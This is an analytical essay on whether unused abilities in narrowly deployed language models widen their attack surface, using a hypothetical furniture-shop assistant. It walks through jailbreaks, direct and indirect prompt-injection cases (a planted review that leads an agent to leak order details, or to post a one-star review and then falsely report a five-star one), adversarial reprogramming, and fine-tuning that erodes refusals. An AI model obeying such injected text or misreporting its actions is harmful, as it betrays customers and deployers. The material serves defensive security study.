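# General abilities in narrowly deployed AI models: do they make the models easier to exploit?

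## General models in narrow jobs, and what it means to exploit one

A large language model is a program trained on a very large and varied body of writing to continue text. Its developers then usually add instruction tuning, which teaches it to carry out instructions, and refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons. The finished model can summarise a contract, write a sonnet, translate Finnish and debug code, but most businesses want only one or two such abilities. An airline that wants to automate flight rebooking, for example, would usually take a general model and give it that one job, which is called narrow deployment. The model's retained capabilities are the abilities it still has but does not need for the job.

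People disagree about whether an assistant is easier to exploit if it keeps abilities its job doesn't require. Some think every unused ability gives attackers another way in, because a support bot that can read a cipher can also understand a harmful request written in one. Others think unused abilities matter little compared with the quality of the refusal training, how readily the model obeys instructions it finds in data, or the assistant's permissions. Much of the disagreement depends on what narrowing does to a model and what counts as exploiting one.

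### Narrowing a model

Suppose a furniture shop wants a support assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions about opening hours, sofa dimensions and assembly, and that can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Our shop is more cautious about what its assistant can do, but less cautious about what it can read. The assistant can look up a customer's orders, read product pages and the customer reviews on them, and issue refunds of up to $50 without a human's approval. It runs on a general model that can also write verse and Python, which the shop will never need.

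The easiest way to narrow the model is a system prompt, a block of text that the shop writes once and its software places ahead of every conversation. It describes the job and the refund rules and tells the model to decline everything else. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's own rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third, so the shop's text is meant to outrank the customer's. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it learned in training, so a model told not to write poems is still able to write them. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "scoping" for making a model answer requests within its job and refuse all others, and reports that a system prompt alone does this poorly.

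A guardrail is a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. The shop might run a small classifier that decides whether each message concerns furniture, or compare messages with an approved list of requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that needs only examples of in-domain requests and rejects or reroutes any other request. These methods don't change the model itself, so a message that gets past the filter can still use the model's full range of abilities. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no classifier gives one answer for the whole message, so an unrelated question can get through if it is sent with a question about sofas.

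Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the job, does change the weights, but the unused abilities mostly seem to survive. Yunis and colleagues trained models on in-job requests paired with proper answers and out-of-job requests paired with a fixed refusal. They then compared the models' internal states at each word fragment before and after training. Ordinary fine-tuning changed those states only near the end of the prompt, and so did a variant that trains the model to prefer the refusal over the answer. A harsher method called Circuit Breakers pushed the states for unwanted requests away from their old positions across the whole prompt, until the model could no longer produce a sensible answer. That comes closer to disabling an ability, but the researchers trained all of these changes as a small add-on and left the original weights intact.

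*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports similar results in small, mostly synthetic models. Fine-tuning rarely altered an underlying ability. It added a thin "wrapper" on top, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought the ability back. The furniture shop's customers can't retrain its model, so they can't use this method to attack it. The result still suggests that the ability remains in the model and can be reached, though it is less certain how well this applies to a large commercial model.

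Training for a single task is the only approach that avoids creating the unwanted ability in the first place. Where a field has enough text, developers can train a model on that field from the start, as they have for science and finance. A cheaper version starts from a model that has had no instruction tuning. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes Jatmo, a method by Piet and colleagues that fine-tunes such a model for one task. The model keeps much of its general knowledge about language but hasn't been taught to follow instructions, so it should process an instruction slipped into its input as ordinary text. The furniture shop probably couldn't use this method for its whole assistant, which has to handle varied requests from customers, but it could use it for a component, such as one that summarises reviews.

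### Four attacks on the shop's assistant

The mildest attack is off-task use. A visitor asks the furniture shop's assistant for a Python script and gets one, at the shop's expense. The script is harmless, and real shopping bots have given out coding advice. More embarrassingly, a visitor might coax the assistant into mocking the shop and publish a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard keeping the chatbot on topic as the largest problem in this kind of application, provided there are sensible controls on customer accounts.

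A second visitor wants instructions for building a phishing site, which the model's developer trained it to refuse. This visitor disguises the request, perhaps as part of a story or in a cipher, so that the model answers anyway, which is called a jailbreak. The jailbreak uses abilities the shop doesn't need, such as writing fiction or decoding text. Because it has nothing to do with furniture, the same disguise might well work on any other product built on the same model.

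The third attacker is a real customer who wants money on terms the shop does not allow. *TACT-Bench* (2026) includes a matched pair of cases. In the honest version, a simulated customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on file. In the adversarial version, the same customer, with the same order and product, tries to get the refund as new store credit sent to an outside email address. When the agent resists, the customer tries a series of tactics, including suggesting that the agent's records are out of date. This is a direct injection that needs hardly any retained capability, because the shop deployed the assistant to discuss orders, check records and issue refunds.

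The last attack is an indirect injection, meaning the attacker never speaks to the assistant. He posts a review of a bookcase that includes text addressed to any AI model that reads it. Later a customer asks whether the bookcase is sturdy, the assistant reads the reviews, and its answer includes a link to the attacker's site with the customer's order details in the URL. *AgentVigil* (2025) reports a similar attack on a local copy of a shopping site. A web agent was collecting opinions on screen protectors when a review from an ordinary customer account led it to URLs the attacker chose. In a scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the planted review is disguised as a change of platform policy. It is meant to make a shopping assistant post a one-star review instead of the user's five-star one, then report that the five-star review went up.

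### Jailbreak and prompt injection, defined

Liu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by what happens to the task. A task consists of an instruction *s* and some data *x*, which the application joins and sends to the model *f*, producing *f*(*s* + *x*). In a prompt injection, the attacker alters the data so that the model receives *s* + *x′* and performs a different task chosen by the attacker. In a jailbreak, the task stays the same, but the model would refuse it as unsafe, so the attacker rewords the prompt until the model performs it. A jailbreak by definition involves something the model should refuse, whereas an injected task can be harmless in itself, such as printing the word "yes" at the end of a job applicant's CV.

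This formal definition covers the bookcase review but not the refund customer, because it assumes that the attacker can alter only the data and that the victim is the application's user. Liu and colleagues treat malicious users as a separate scenario in which the application is the victim. Customer service requires the broader definition in Zhang's *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which includes both direct injections through the conversation and indirect ones through outside content. Combining these accounts, we can define a prompt injection as text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the deployer's. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

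Injection works because the shop's rules, the customer's message and the bookcase reviews all reach the model in one stream of text. A database can enforce a separation between commands and stored data, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

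These definitions overlap, and some cases are borderline. If a visitor talks the assistant into giving programming help that the system prompt forbids, that is off-task use and, strictly, also a direct injection. If the system prompt never mentioned programming, it is only off-task use, because the visitor has overridden no instruction. A customer who lies about a broken lamp is also a borderline case, since he deceives the assistant much as he would deceive a human clerk. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) includes such lies among its attacks, such as a customer's false claim to have travel insurance.

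Other sources use these terms more loosely. Willison (2024), the researcher who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard security catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks.

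### Three questions inside "exploitable"

Calling the shop's assistant exploitable could mean that there are many ways to attack it, that an attack is likely to succeed, or that a successful attack is worth a lot. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to make it misbehave. An ability to read ciphers may add a route for attack. Letting the assistant read reviews also adds one, but that is the shop's choice about data and doesn't change the model's abilities. More routes don't necessarily mean more danger, because an attacker who can choose will take the best one available. A tenth route matters if it works better than the other nine, or if the shop has already closed those.

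The usual measure of likelihood is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, under a stated judge and a stated number of tries. The rate depends heavily on both conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates count goals achieved, and a goal may get one try or hundreds. If a single try has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They chose 392 because an earlier study allowed one jailbreak method 392 responses per goal and a rival method only one. That study reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the rival, and concluded that the first was more effective. Extra tries also raised the success rate in a customer service test, though by less. Nakash and colleagues set a team of attacking models on an airline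 agent built on GPT-4o, counting a success only when the agent took a specific unauthorised action. The attacking models succeeded 70% of the time with one try and about 84% with three.

Errors by the judge, often another language model, can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

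When an attack's success is scored by how well the model does the attacker's task, a model that summarises badly can look resistant to injected summarisation tasks even if it obeys the attacker every time. Liu and colleagues score the quality of the injected task's result, but they also compute a "matching rate", which compares the model's output under attack with its output when asked for that task openly. Across ten models, injected summarisation tasks scored 0.34 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second.

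The value of a successful attack depends mostly on things outside the model. David C equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. For the furniture shop, that means $50 per refund, plus whatever the order records reveal. Raising the refund limit to $5,000 would make a success a hundred times more valuable without changing the routes of attack or the odds of each attempt. Jailbreaks are different because the attacker wants the content itself, and a more able model may write a better phishing site.

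### Breadth and capability level

"More capable" can also mean two things in this dispute. Breadth is how many kinds of task a model can do. Capability level is how well it does them, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks or approximate by model size. Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-13b-chat, two of the general chat models that Liu and colleagues tested, differ in level but hardly at all in breadth. They attempt much the same range of tasks, and the 13-billion-parameter model generally does them better. A model trained only to summarise furniture reviews would differ from the shop's general model in breadth alone if it summarised them just as well and could do nothing else.

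The claim about unused abilities concerns breadth, so a clean test would compare the general model with the review summariser. Most attack studies instead compare general models of different sizes, which is much easier to arrange but varies their level of skill. Breadth and level are not fully independent, since a larger model may read a cipher that a smaller one can't, and so gain a new kind of task as well as more skill. Restricting a model to one job can also make it look narrower than it is. An assistant fine-tuned to refuse everything except furniture questions looks narrow to an ordinary customer, but if its other abilities survive, an attacker who gets past the refusals has access to a broad model.

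## The case that unused abilities give attackers more ways in

Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have argued that a system should have no more power than its job requires. People who worry that a furniture shop's support bot can write Python are mostly applying that advice to language models.

### Least privilege and least functionality

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that many people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused.

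Strictly, least privilege concerns what a program is allowed to access rather than what it is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose boarding agents can print the passenger list for a flight, while its reservation agents can't. The reservation agents are presumably able to read a passenger list, but the airline doesn't give them one. In the furniture shop, least privilege covers the $50 refund limit but not the model's skill at Python. Some researchers have stretched the term to cover abilities as well, proposing "least-privilege language models".

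A rule called least functionality is closer to the claim about unused abilities. It appears in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this rule, an organisation configures a system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission and restricts the rest. NIST notes that running several services from one component is convenient but riskier than limiting what the component provides, and recommends a single function per component where feasible. A general model working as a support bot can do far more than that single function.

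Saltzer and Schroeder also thought that designers should specify what is permitted and block everything else by default. If a designer makes a mistake in a list of permissions, a legitimate user probably gets turned away, and someone notices quickly. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets the wrong person in, perhaps without anyone noticing. Refusal training is closer to a list of prohibitions, because the model answers any request that it hasn't learned to decline, whereas scoping blocks everything outside the permitted tasks.

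*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) also formalizes the idea that more features mean more exposure. It defines the attack surface as a triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* is the set of methods (pieces of the program) through which data enters or leaves, *C* is the set of channels, such as network connections, and *I* is the set of stored items that an outsider could tamper with, such as files the program reads. Each item in these sets gets a score equal to its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. The measurement consists of three totals, one for each set. Manadhata and colleagues score the items instead of just counting them because a method that runs with full administrator rights is a more likely target than one that doesn't.

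They designed the measure for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers. They take a large attack surface to mean that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws a system has with less effort and do more damage, but not that the system has many flaws. Since most code has some flaws, they consider it prudent to choose the system with the smaller surface.

This triple has no obvious place for the ability to write a sonnet. If the shop replaced its general model with a narrow one but kept the same chat window, tools and customer reviews, the methods, channels and untrusted data would stay the same, and so would the measured attack surface. The measurement would change only if we counted each ability as a method that an attacker can call through the chat window, which seems reasonable but extends the original definition. Even then, Manadhata and colleagues estimate a method's damage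 potential from its privileges, and being able to write sonnets gives the assistant no extra access to refunds.

### The argument applied to language models

The fullest statement of the idea for language models comes from Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers. They argue that the many tricks for attacking models, which can look like an arbitrary collection, all trace back to basic abilities and to the way developers train models. They sort the attacks into four groups:

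- **Completion.** These attacks exploit a model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives, which it learns before any instruction tuning.
- **Instructions.** These exploit abilities that instruction tuning adds, such as playing a character or answering in a set format.
- **Generalisation.** These rely on abilities that carry over to places where safety training is thin, such as rarer languages and ciphers.
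- **Manipulation.** These change the model's weights or settings directly, which a visitor to the furniture shop's website can't do.

Instruction tuning matters most here because it produces many of the abilities a support bot doesn't need. Lin and colleagues write that training for creative writing, code completion and role-play creates "a vast space for attackers to compose attacks". They see a conflict between following instructions and detecting malicious intent, which gets worse as a request includes more constraints. An attacker can also use an ability that looks harmless. For example, models that have learned from code can join fragments of text, so an attacker can split up a suspicious word to get it past a filter that looks for that word.

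The argument for removing unused abilities can be written in four steps:

1. An attack has to work through some ability of the model.
2. Each extra ability adds inputs that the safeguards must cover.
3. The safeguards cover those inputs imperfectly.
4. So removing abilities that the job doesn't need removes routes of attack.

An attack has to use some ability of the model, but the job often requires that ability, as it did in the case of the customer who wanted his refund as store credit. Attacks in the completion group work even on models without instruction tuning. Narrowing a model could therefore prevent some attacks, but many would still work.

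Attackers can combine abilities, so each extra ability adds more than its own inputs to cover. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which Fu and colleagues asked models to summarise harmful text and then translate it. Ten abilities make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most of those pairs are probably useless to an attacker, but a safety team doesn't know in advance which ones.

There is good evidence that safeguards cover different abilities unevenly. Fu and colleagues gave models the same harmful material under several different tasks. Summarisation and translation were more vulnerable than answering open questions, which the researchers traced to an uneven mix of tasks in safety training. Languages show a similar pattern. When Shen and colleagues gave models safety training in many languages, the rate of harmful responses fell by 10–30% in languages with plenty of training text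 and by less than 10% in languages with little. Deng and colleagues tried something similar and cut the rate of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 0.6, but their measure of the model's usefulness also fell, from 0.45 to 0.35. Patching a model one ability at a time seems slow, and it can make the model less useful.

However, not all of these findings favour narrowing. Summarisation was one of the more vulnerable tasks, and a model that summarises furniture reviews would still need it even if the shop removed every other ability. Lin and colleagues also note that many of the generalisation attacks work only on highly capable models such as GPT-4, so some of the danger comes from a model's level of capability rather than its breadth. A survey of attacks can show that attackers use these abilities, but not how often attackers would fail without them.

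### Twenty routes at 2% each

Suppose a visitor wants the shop's assistant to write a phishing page, and the model's unused abilities give him twenty ways to disguise the request, each with a 2% chance of working. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the shop could cut the number of ways to five, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. On these assumptions the view looks very strong, since risks that each seem negligible add up to a serious one.

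Now suppose that all twenty disguises face the same safeguard. The shop might have a guardrail that checks the finished answer for phishing pages, however the visitor phrased the request. The disguises then all work or all fail, depending on whether the guardrail catches this particular page. The visitor's chance of success is 2% with either twenty routes or one, so removing abilities doesn't reduce it.

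Real models are probably somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that a shared safeguard fails and *r* the chance that any one route works when the shared safeguard holds. The chance that at least one of twenty routes works is then 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)²⁰. If *c* is 1% and *r* is slightly over 1%, each route still has a 2% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one works is about 19%. This total depends heavily on how much the routes have in common, which can't be worked out from their individual success rates alone. Researchers would need to record which harmful requests get through by each route and check whether they are mostly the same ones.

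Retries complicate this further. If each attempt by the same route had an independent 2% chance of success, twenty attempts would give the visitor the same 33% chance without the other nineteen abilities. A new ability helps him only if switching to it gives him better odds than trying the old route again. That is plausible in some cases. For example, a model that has refused ten rewordings of a request in English might well refuse an eleventh, but answer in a language that its safety training barely covered.

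The benefit of cutting twenty routes to five also depends on the success rate of each remaining route staying at 2%. If the change raised that rate to about 7.8%, the attacker's overall chance of success would be back at 33%. If all the routes share a single safeguard, removing some of them brings no benefit, so any weakening of the safeguard leaves the shop worse off than before.

Removing abilities could weaken the safeguards. For example, the shop might have to retrain the model, which might make its refusals less reliable, or the safeguards might have depended on the removed ability. Lin and colleagues describe euphemistic requests as a challenge to a model's ability to reason about what the user really wants, so a model that reasons less well may be easier to fool. Safeguards could also improve, since a safety team with fewer abilities to cover can test each one more thoroughly. The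 four-step argument therefore needs another premise, that the safeguards on the remaining abilities stay at least as good as they were.

### Stripping unused code from ordinary software

Conventional software has a similar problem, and researchers have studied it for longer. cURL, a program for transferring data, supports 23 protocols, and hardly anyone needs all of them. Debloating removes the code for features that a particular group of users doesn't need. If unused abilities are a security problem, debloated programs should be harder to attack.

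The most encouraging evidence comes from *Less is More* (Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019), which tested debloating, or deleting unused code, on four popular web applications, including WordPress and the online shop software Magento. To find out which code people needed, the researchers recorded what ran while they automated the steps in 46 online tutorials, crawled the applications, ran vulnerability scanners and clicked on pages at random. Deleting unused functions made the applications about 47% smaller on average, and deleting only whole unused files made them 33% smaller. Debloating removed up to 60% of the 69 known vulnerabilities that the researchers had traced to specific places in the code, and they ran real exploits to confirm that the removed vulnerabilities no longer worked.

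One of the paper's motivating examples closely parallels the worry about language models. Symfony, a framework for building websites, supported an old type of header that an attacker could use to get around access controls. Drupal, a popular content management system, used Symfony's libraries and so had the same vulnerability. Neither project's developers had written the faulty code, which Symfony had derived from another framework. A site that never used the header could have avoided the vulnerability by deleting the feature. The furniture shop is in a similar position because its model has many abilities that the shop didn't ask for and that someone else put there.

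Brown and Pande (2019) are much less encouraging in *Is Less Really More?*, which examines code reuse attacks. In these attacks, an attacker takes control of a running program and does harm using only code the program already contains, by chaining together short sequences of instructions called gadgets. Many debloating researchers had counted the gadgets before and after debloating and presented the drop as evidence of better security. Brown and Pande argue that the total is irrelevant, because an attacker needs certain gadgets, and removing others doesn't help if those or equivalent ones remain. Earlier research had already shown that attackers can manage without a large or varied set.

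Brown and Pande also found that debloating creates new gadgets. When a programmer deletes source code, the compiler may translate the rest into differently arranged machine instructions. In one function from cURL's library, deleting eight lines eliminated one gadget and introduced two. They produced 21 debloated versions of 13 programs. The total number of gadgets fell in every version, but they found on closer analysis that new gadgets had made security worse in a significant number of their scenarios.

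Later evidence on debloating tools is also discouraging. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), by Brown and other colleagues, reports that only 13% of attempts produced a program that was sound and robust, and that the tools typically didn't improve security significantly. A shop that narrowed its model could likewise end up with an assistant that mishandles some customers' orders and is no harder to attack.

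These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of attack. Amin Azad and colleagues counted flaws inside unused features, and deleting a feature deletes its flaws. Brown and Pande studied attacks built from individually harmless pieces, where an attacker who loses one piece can often find a substitute. Language models face both kinds. A rare language that safety training barely reached is like Symfony's old header, and removing it would probably close that route. But many jailbreaks are more like code reuse. The attacker combines ordinary abilities, such as summarising and translating, and can presumably switch to others if the shop removes one. For those attacks, counting the abilities removed could be as misleading as counting gadgets.

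### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Debloating works on code that engineers can locate. Amin Azad and colleagues could record which functions ran, delete the others and check that nothing tried to call them. A language model's abilities all use the same weights, so there is no separate block for sonnets that an engineer could delete. Fine-tuning mostly leaves an unwanted ability in place, so it is closer to hiding a menu item than to deleting the code behind it. The four-step argument is about removing abilities, so it gives much less support to methods that only discourage their use.

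Abilities also overlap in ways that software features usually don't. The shop doesn't need fiction, but a model that can follow a customer's long account of a late delivery already has much of what it needs to follow a story. Translation becomes useful when a customer writes in from Finland. The shop also can't shut off an ability the way an administrator disables an unused network port, because every request arrives through the same chat window as ordinary questions about sofas.

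Shared weights can also help the defender. In ordinary software, a fix to one feature usually does nothing for an unrelated one. But a model that learns to refuse phishing requests in English may also refuse some of them in Finnish, without any Finnish safety training. The more refusals carry over, the closer the model is to having one shared safeguard, and the less each extra ability adds to the risk. The task and language results in Lin and colleagues' survey suggest that refusals carry over only partly. Unused abilities may therefore still be dangerous, but the 33% figure looks more like an upper limit than an estimate for twenty routes at 2% each.

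## The case that something other than breadth decides

Suppose the furniture shop bought a model that could only discuss furniture and orders. The visitor who wanted a free Python script wouldn't get one, and the visitor who wanted a phishing site very probably wouldn't either. But the customer who wants his refund as store credit could still try his story, and the model would still read the planted bookcase review. The shop would still be exposed to the two attacks that lose it money or customer data.

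People who doubt that breadth matters much have four independent arguments. The abilities a job requires are already enough for many attacks. A narrow model may confuse instructions with data just as a broad one does. General ability helps a model recognise an attack. And specialising a model can remove its refusals while leaving its abilities in place.

### What the job already supplies

A support assistant has to read ordinary language, work out what a customer wants and act on it. An attacker who lies about a broken lamp exploits only these abilities. The attacks that Nakash and colleagues ran on an airline agent also worked through ordinary customer conversation, and removing the abilities they relied on would have left the agent unable to do its job.

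*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) reports a more surprising result, from models that don't handle language. The models were six image classifiers that had learned only to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers made them do other jobs by altering only the input image, which the paper calls adversarial reprogramming.

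One of the new tasks was counting squares. The researchers placed a small picture containing one to ten squares at the centre of a larger image and filled the border with a coloured pattern. They assigned an ImageNet category to each count, such as "white shark" for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Then they adjusted the border over many training steps until the classifier's answers matched the assigned categories. If the classifier computes *f* and the attacker wants a different function *g*, the attacker looks for a way to change the inputs, *h*₁, and a way to read the outputs, *h*₂, such that *h*₂(*f*(*h*₁(*x*))) = *g*(*x*). Here *h*₁ adds the border and *h*₂ converts the categories back into counts. The same border works for every picture, so once the attacker has it, the classifier does nearly all the computing.

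The reprogrammed classifiers were 97.6% to 99.99% accurate at counting squares, 95% to 97.5% at identifying handwritten digits they hadn't seen before, and 59% to 69% at sorting small photographs into ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made almost no difference, so the attack didn't depend on the digits looking like ImageNet photographs. A classifier that its developers had hardened against ordinary adversarial images was just as easy to reprogram for digits.

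Training a model for one job doesn't guarantee that it can do only that job, even when its answers come from a fixed list. The flexibility comes from the computation the model has learned. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a linear model would resist such repurposing. Its output is a weighted sum, *v*·*x* + *w*·*b*, where *x* is the picture and *b* the border, so the border can only add a constant. That constant can push the model towards one answer, but it can't change how the model processes the picture, as a border can in a deep network.

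Part of this result, however, could support the view that breadth matters. When the researchers tried the digit task on networks with random weights, five of the six reached only 10% to 45% accuracy. Learning to sort photographs had apparently given the classifiers general-purpose machinery beyond their stated task, which is close to what "retained capability" means. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still treated the role of training as a central question. It also lists later work that repurposed ImageNet classifiers to sort DNA sequences and to judge the sentiment of sentences.

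The result is limited evidence about support bots. Elsayed and colleagues needed the classifier's weights to calculate the border, and the shop's visitors don't have those. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) describes a version for text that doesn't need the weights, because it learns by trial and error from the classifier's answers. But all these attacks got classifiers to do only simple sorting tasks. An attacker might steal some computing power, for example to solve captchas, but no border will make an image classifier write a phishing page, because it can only output category names. A narrow output therefore limits the harm. A model that writes free text about sofas has a far wider output, and these experiments don't show how much else an attacker could get from it.

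### Professional settings that relax safeguards

Some narrow jobs also provide a context in which jailbreaks are more likely to work. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how professional contexts affect refusals in Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, using eight harmful requests from different fields. A context from the same field as the request generally made the answers more harmful than a context from another field did. In a virology context, answers to a request about synthesising a virus scored between 0.78 and 0.96 for harmfulness, on a scale where 1 means full compliance. Some contexts relaxed the safeguards for all kinds of hazard, not just those in their own field.

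The researchers then built a full attack based on this general effect and gave it many tries at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-5.2 and on all of them against six other models: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also succeeded on every one of 100 harmful medical requests against two medical models, Meditron3-8B and BioMistral-7B. In a check on 20 requests, human judges counted 65% to 90% of the attacks as successes, depending on the model, while language-model judges counted 85% to 100%. The researchers added a correction for this bias to their main results.

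An assistant for virologists works in a virology context all day, and that context may weaken the safeguards it most needs. Removing its ability to write sonnets wouldn't change that. The furniture shop's assistant poses less risk, because the furniture trade involves few serious hazards. However, Hung and colleagues tested the effect of field-specific contexts only on general models, and on the medical models they ran only the full attack. Their results don't show whether a specialist assistant is easier to jailbreak than a general model in the same setting.

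### One stream for instructions and data

The bookcase review exploits the fact that the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and the attack doesn't depend on the model's ability to write verse or Python. An assistant that handled only furniture but took requests in plain language would still have to follow instructions, so it could still follow the wrong ones. The argument is weaker for a component that performs one fixed operation, such as a review summariser built with Jatmo, which was not trained to follow instructions in general.

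*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives some support to the idea that obedience is the underlying weakness. Agents that use tools keep some state outside the model, such as a registry that links a tool's name to the code it runs. A "persistent semantic entity" is something that is stored in this state under a name, becomes active again when a later event occurs, and can spread to other sessions or agents. Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas, and measured how often a model's answers reflected them. All 20 models in the main comparison were susceptible, at rates from 20% to 100% with a median of 70%. Wang's interpretation is that a model "treats injected directives the same way it treats legitimate user instructions", so the training that makes it useful also makes it vulnerable.

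Two specialised models came near the top of the range. Qwen3-coder-480B, a programming model, was contaminated in 80% of 25 runs, and Qwen3-VL-235B, which handles images as well as text, in all 20 of its runs. Wang suggests that both specialities require aggressive instruction-following. This is only a weak association. Two small programming models from the same company scored 20% and 30%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, scored 100% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 96%. Qwen3-VL-235B can also do more kinds of task than a text-only model, so its score could equally support the breadth view.

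The scores may also be too high. The 20-model comparison relied partly on keyword matching, which can mistake a correction such as "not Lyon, but Paris" for acceptance of the planted claim that Lyon is the capital of France. In a separate experiment with a language model as judge, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 50%. The type of work also seemed to matter a great deal. The same kind of injection succeeded 98.9% of the time in security analysis, 36.7% in information retrieval and 27.8% in code recommendation. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the job a business gives its assistant could affect how easily it is exploited as much as the choice of model does.

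### Recognising an attack takes ability too

Hung and colleagues describe refusal training as paradoxical because a model has to understand a harmful request before it can reliably refuse it. A furniture store's model that had never learned about phishing couldn't write a phishing page, but it might also fail to notice anything suspicious in a review that asks it to put a customer's order details into a link.

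Wang's experiments include a small example of knowledge working as a defence. Llama-3.1-8B rejected the planted claim about Lyon in all ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini also corrected planted falsehoods, while two Qwen models specialised for programming kept repeating them. The four models also differ in maker and size, so the programming training may not be why the Qwen models did worse. Planted preferences, such as always recommending a certain programming language, persisted in every model that Wang followed over time. No fact contradicts a preference, so general knowledge gives the model no reason to reject it.

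*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) makes a larger comparison. It put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open models, whose weights can be downloaded, and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Among the open models, the larger and newer ones were safer. Models refused superficially plausible instructions, such as changing the settings on a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones. That fits the argument, since it takes more understanding to see why a change of oxygen supply is dangerous than to see why the robot shouldn't smash an alarm panel.

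However, size and release date measure capability level, not breadth, and the newer and proprietary models probably had better safety training. The instructions were also undisguised. When an attacker hides an instruction, a more able model may be better at spotting it but also better at carrying it out, so ability could help either the defender or the attacker.

### How specialising can strip refusals

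The best-supported argument is that businesses make their models less safe when they specialise them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful intent. They measured the share of harmful test requests that drew harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4. One pass through Alpaca raised this share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1% for the same two models, respectively.

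Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, but not enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was still 19.7% with 500 of them added to Alpaca, and 22.1% with 1,000. For Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety.

Alpaca and Dolly cover a broad range of tasks, so these experiments say little about training for one narrow job. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared the two directly. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions in all, and counted a version's refusals as weakened if it complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original did. For seven of the models, they ran the same short training three times on each dataset, which gives 21 versions per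 dataset:

| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mixed instructions | 21 |
| Dolly | Mixed instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

The median rise in compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three failures with maths problems came from one model, OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused when asked how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on maths, but after the same amount of training on Alpaca it began to plan the robbery.

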